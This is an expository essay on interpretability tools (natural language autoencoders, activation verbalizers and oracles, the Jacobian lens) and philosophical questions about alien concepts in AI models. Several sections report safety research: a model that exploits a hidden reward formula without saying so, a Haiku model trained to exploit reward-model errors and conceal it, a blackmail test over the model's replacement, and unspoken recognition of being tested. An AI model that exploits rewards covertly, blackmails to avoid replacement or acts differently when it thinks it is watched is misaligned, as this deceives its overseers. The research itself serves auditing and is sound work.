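### Editing a description to steer the model

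Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried such edits on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model would end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout one description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one resulting activation from the other, and added the difference to Opus 4.6's activation at the line break.

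When the push was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The researchers count about half the attempts as successful, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme when they replaced the activation entirely with the one built from the edited description. The same replacement worked consistently on the smaller Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier work had located its rhyme planning.

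Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the push in this experiment may have just made the word "mouse" more likely. Their second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised. Steering with the difference between the original and edited versions produced more odd answers than steering with a random direction, although the edit did not ask for odd numbers. They take this as evidence that the descriptions capture a belief about the situation, which the model forms before it chooses a number.

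*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker reading. The difference between the two activations contains the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and steering would affect all three in the same way. The effect is also fragile, since Opus 4.6's answers depended on the size of the reward and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

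The edits test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. The parts shared by both versions of a description tend to cancel when the researchers subtract one activation from the other. The edit to the rabbit description worked even though the description contained invented material, including the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer". A successful edit is therefore evidence that the reconstructor maps "mouse" and "penalised" to roughly the right places in activation space, but not that the rest of the description was true.

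### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description made up of a list of words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by the claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list. If so, deleting the claim will not affect the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, will lower the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the rebuilt activation.

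They connect this with Frege's distinction between sense and reference. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first would help explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If a reconstructor needed only the reference, either description would work equally well.

An early result from a similar method suggests the same thing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in work by Chalnev, descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. However, linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

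False statements can even improve reconstruction. Suppose one coordinate of an activation measures how much a passage concerns the Korean court, another measures how much it reads like an old chronicle, and their values are $(1.0,\ 0.9)$. The reconstructor might build $(0.9,\ 0.4)$ from the true description "Korean court history", for a squared error of 0.26. If the verbalizer falsely adds that the passage names a certain royal chronicle, the reconstructor might build $(1.0,\ 0.8)$, which reduces the error to 0.01.

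Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar errors. For one passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about a text's theme were true more often than statements about its details, and most false statements were at least related to the text. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm anything important by other methods.

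They also deleted statements one at a time to measure how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements hurt it more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false statements hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones, though both trends were noisy. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, even though true statements seemed to help reconstruction more. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

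Šekrst and Geld argue that closeness explains this pattern better than truth does, since true statements are on average the closest to the text. That seems right for the loss. The descriptions can still be useful, because a description that is close to the truth will usually get the theme right. But all the deleted statements were about the input text, which researchers can check them against. Nobody could say how often statements about the model's own processing were false.

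### Descriptions of suspicion

Safety researchers most want to use verbalizers when a model's output doesn't reveal what the model represents. One such case is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the verbalizer's description of one of its activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

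To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the description of each. They counted a response as aware if even one description mentioned an evaluation in the right way. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, no response expressed awareness in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 26% for a set of programming problems, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

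The comparison with ordinary use is essential because a response counts as aware if the grader flags just one of its 50 descriptions, which can easily happen by mistake. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of responses would count as aware by accident, since $1-0.999^{50}\approx 0.05$. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such accidents are rarer than this.

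The researchers say they cannot observe the model's belief, so they checked whether the measure changed as a belief should. It rose when they steered the model with a direction for evaluation awareness and fell when they steered the other way. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to look more like requests from real users. They do not claim that a rate of 20% means the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. In the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which suspicion of being tested appeared openly in the model's responses, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

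Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial-looking prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would have changed in the same way. Probes for truth had the same problem, because they could have been tracking popular opinion instead. In some cases the verbalizer named the benchmark, but a person can recognise an exam question without believing they are sitting the exam. To separate recognition from belief, researchers could have a user paste in a well-known benchmark question and convincingly explain that it is for a quiz night. If the measure stayed high, it would probably be tracking the format.

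### Whose knowledge a description conveys

A verbalizer is itself a language model with broad general knowledge, so a correct description may come from its own memory. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information about a model privileged if one can get it only by looking inside the model. They tested two earlier verbalization methods, one of which, like activation oracles, trains the verbalizer to answer questions.

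First, they gave the verbalizer's underlying model only the text and the question, with no activation. The questions came from a standard test of facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3, the trained verbalizer and the model given only the text both answered 64% correctly on average. With Ministral, the model given only the text did better, with 68% against the verbalizer's 61%. They also trained a network to recover the text from the activations, and answering from the recovered text often worked about as well as using the verbalizer. A verbalizer could therefore do well on this test by working out what the input was and then answering with facts learned in training.

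Next, the researchers fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people that the verbalizer had not seen, so it could not know the facts in them. When people's attributes fitted their names, the trained verbalizer gave the right country 72% of the time, which it could do by guessing from the name. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. When they made up the names and attributes too, the verbalizer scored zero on all six attributes.

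They also ran the reverse test, in which the verbalizer had been trained on facts about invented people and the target had not. A faithful verbalizer should have had nothing to report, but this one gave the right attribute between 12% and 45% of the time. Guessing would account for some of that, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. The higher figures still suggest that the verbalizer was attributing information from its own training to the target.

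These results are serious, but they leave open the possibility that verbalizers sometimes convey privileged information. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles named secret words that the oracles' own training had not taught them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave natural language autoencoders the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's, and the autoencoders recovered the secret word for most of the secret-keeping models. A test for privileged information should use facts that the target has and the verbalizer lacks.

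Anthropic's best practical result does not meet this condition. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5, partly on documents about an invented study of reward models' mistakes, to exploit those mistakes and conceal what it was doing. Without access to the training data, an automated auditor found the underlying motive 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented study. Autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activations contributed something. Whether the clue came from the audited model or the verbalizer may not matter to an auditor, but it matters a lot for a claim about what a particular activation represents.

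### Oracles that learn not to report

A verbalizer may also omit information that the activations contain. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned models to hide words such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained an oracle on the activations of each. Training on the "leaf" model made the oracle worse at finding "leaf", although one might expect it to specialize in that word.

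The effect was clearest for models that gave hints and had no other fine-tuning. An oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same hidden word only 35%. Probes could still decode the word from the oracle's activations, so the information reached the oracle but not its answer. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was in the background of every training example and none of the questions were about it.

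The study covers a word game and one model with 8 billion parameters, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse to discuss the secret. Even so, an auditor could face the same problem. If a model has a concealed aim that affects all its activations, an oracle trained on that model might learn to treat the aim as background. The oracle's failure to mention a concealed aim would then be very weak evidence that the model had none.

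### What a model is ready to say

Another approach uses the target model's own vocabulary and needs no verbalizer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. A small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, leads to changes in the last layer at that position and the ones after it. The Jacobian is the table of slopes that relates the two. The researchers average it over positions and a thousand prompts:

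$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t'\ge t$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applies the step that normally turns the last layer into scores for the next token. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging over contexts is important because the method is meant to find states that make a word more likely in general, and a state may lead to a word in one context for reasons specific to that context.

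When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the high-scoring words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens can't consistently swap "king" and "queen", because the model's own output determines which word belongs to which direction. But it finds a tendency to say "king", which is less than a representation of kings. A direction for "bat" might combine the animal and the piece of sports equipment. The basic version of the lens also handles only single tokens. A high score for "rabbit" doesn't show whether the model plans to write about a rabbit, remembers one or is trying to avoid the subject.

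Gurnee and colleagues report that most of a model's features lie outside the set of states that the lens picks out. When they suppressed the states in that set, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. People may still be able to put the remaining features into words. For example, models represent the part of speech of the current word and the length of a line in characters, and we can easily describe both even if the model is not ready to mention them.

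### Contents with no human word

Some states may have contents that no existing word expresses. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a system that searches medical, weather and traffic data to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a crucial factor and gives as examples some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an unnamed disease, in which case we only need a new name. Or it might cut across all our categories, so we wouldn't know what to look for. In a more extreme case, a system that makes maps keeps redesigning its own conventions until people no longer recognise the results as maps.

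The 20% to 40% of variance that natural language autoencoders leave unexplained may be content of this kind, but it could equally come from short descriptions, imperfect training or differences between activations that the model never uses. Even accurate reconstruction would not show that English has words for everything in an activation, because a text could identify an activation without explaining what it represents. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2500}$ texts of 500 tokens, far more than are needed to give every activation its own text. Similarly, "whatever those patients, those birds and that weather have in common" might identify the factor perfectly well without telling the reader what it was.

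Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with alien content. In bridging, we find a content of our own that is similar to the alien one or overlaps with it, much as a verbal description captures part of a painting. In integration, we acquire the alien content ourselves, for example by introducing the word "gloobish" for the property that makes the system's red light flash.

Cappelen and Dever distinguish two things "gloobish" could mean. It might be short for "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Or we might use the system only to fix which property we mean, after which the word stands for that property directly. If engineers had wired the light to flash for rain, rainy days would have been gloobish on the first reading but not on the second. Only the second reading gives us the content itself. Cappelen and Dever think it is much harder to achieve, because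 we need to know what relation to the system would make our word mean what its state means. That depends on what gives the system's states their content, which might be very different from what gives our words theirs.

People can sometimes learn such a category from examples. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They found directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from the ones it rejected. They kept the directions that differed from human play and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then studied positions illustrating these concepts, together with AlphaZero's choices, and afterwards solved more of the related puzzles, without anyone having to put the concepts into words. The study was small. A handful of positions will also fit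 more than one concept, just as a linguist's few sightings of rabbits fit more than one translation of a word, so the grandmasters may have learned something that only overlaps with what AlphaZero represents.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that researchers should invent words for concepts that people and models do not share. They add a new token to a model's vocabulary and train only that token's vector until using the word has the intended effect. Their first examples were words that controlled the length of an answer and the variety among several answers. People already understand length and variety, so the experiments show that a model can learn a new word, but do not yet show that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from one.

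In later work, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to define such words and tested each definition by substituting it for the word in a prompt. Some of the definitions that worked contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, English words that affect the model much as the invented word does, although a human reader would see no connection between the two.
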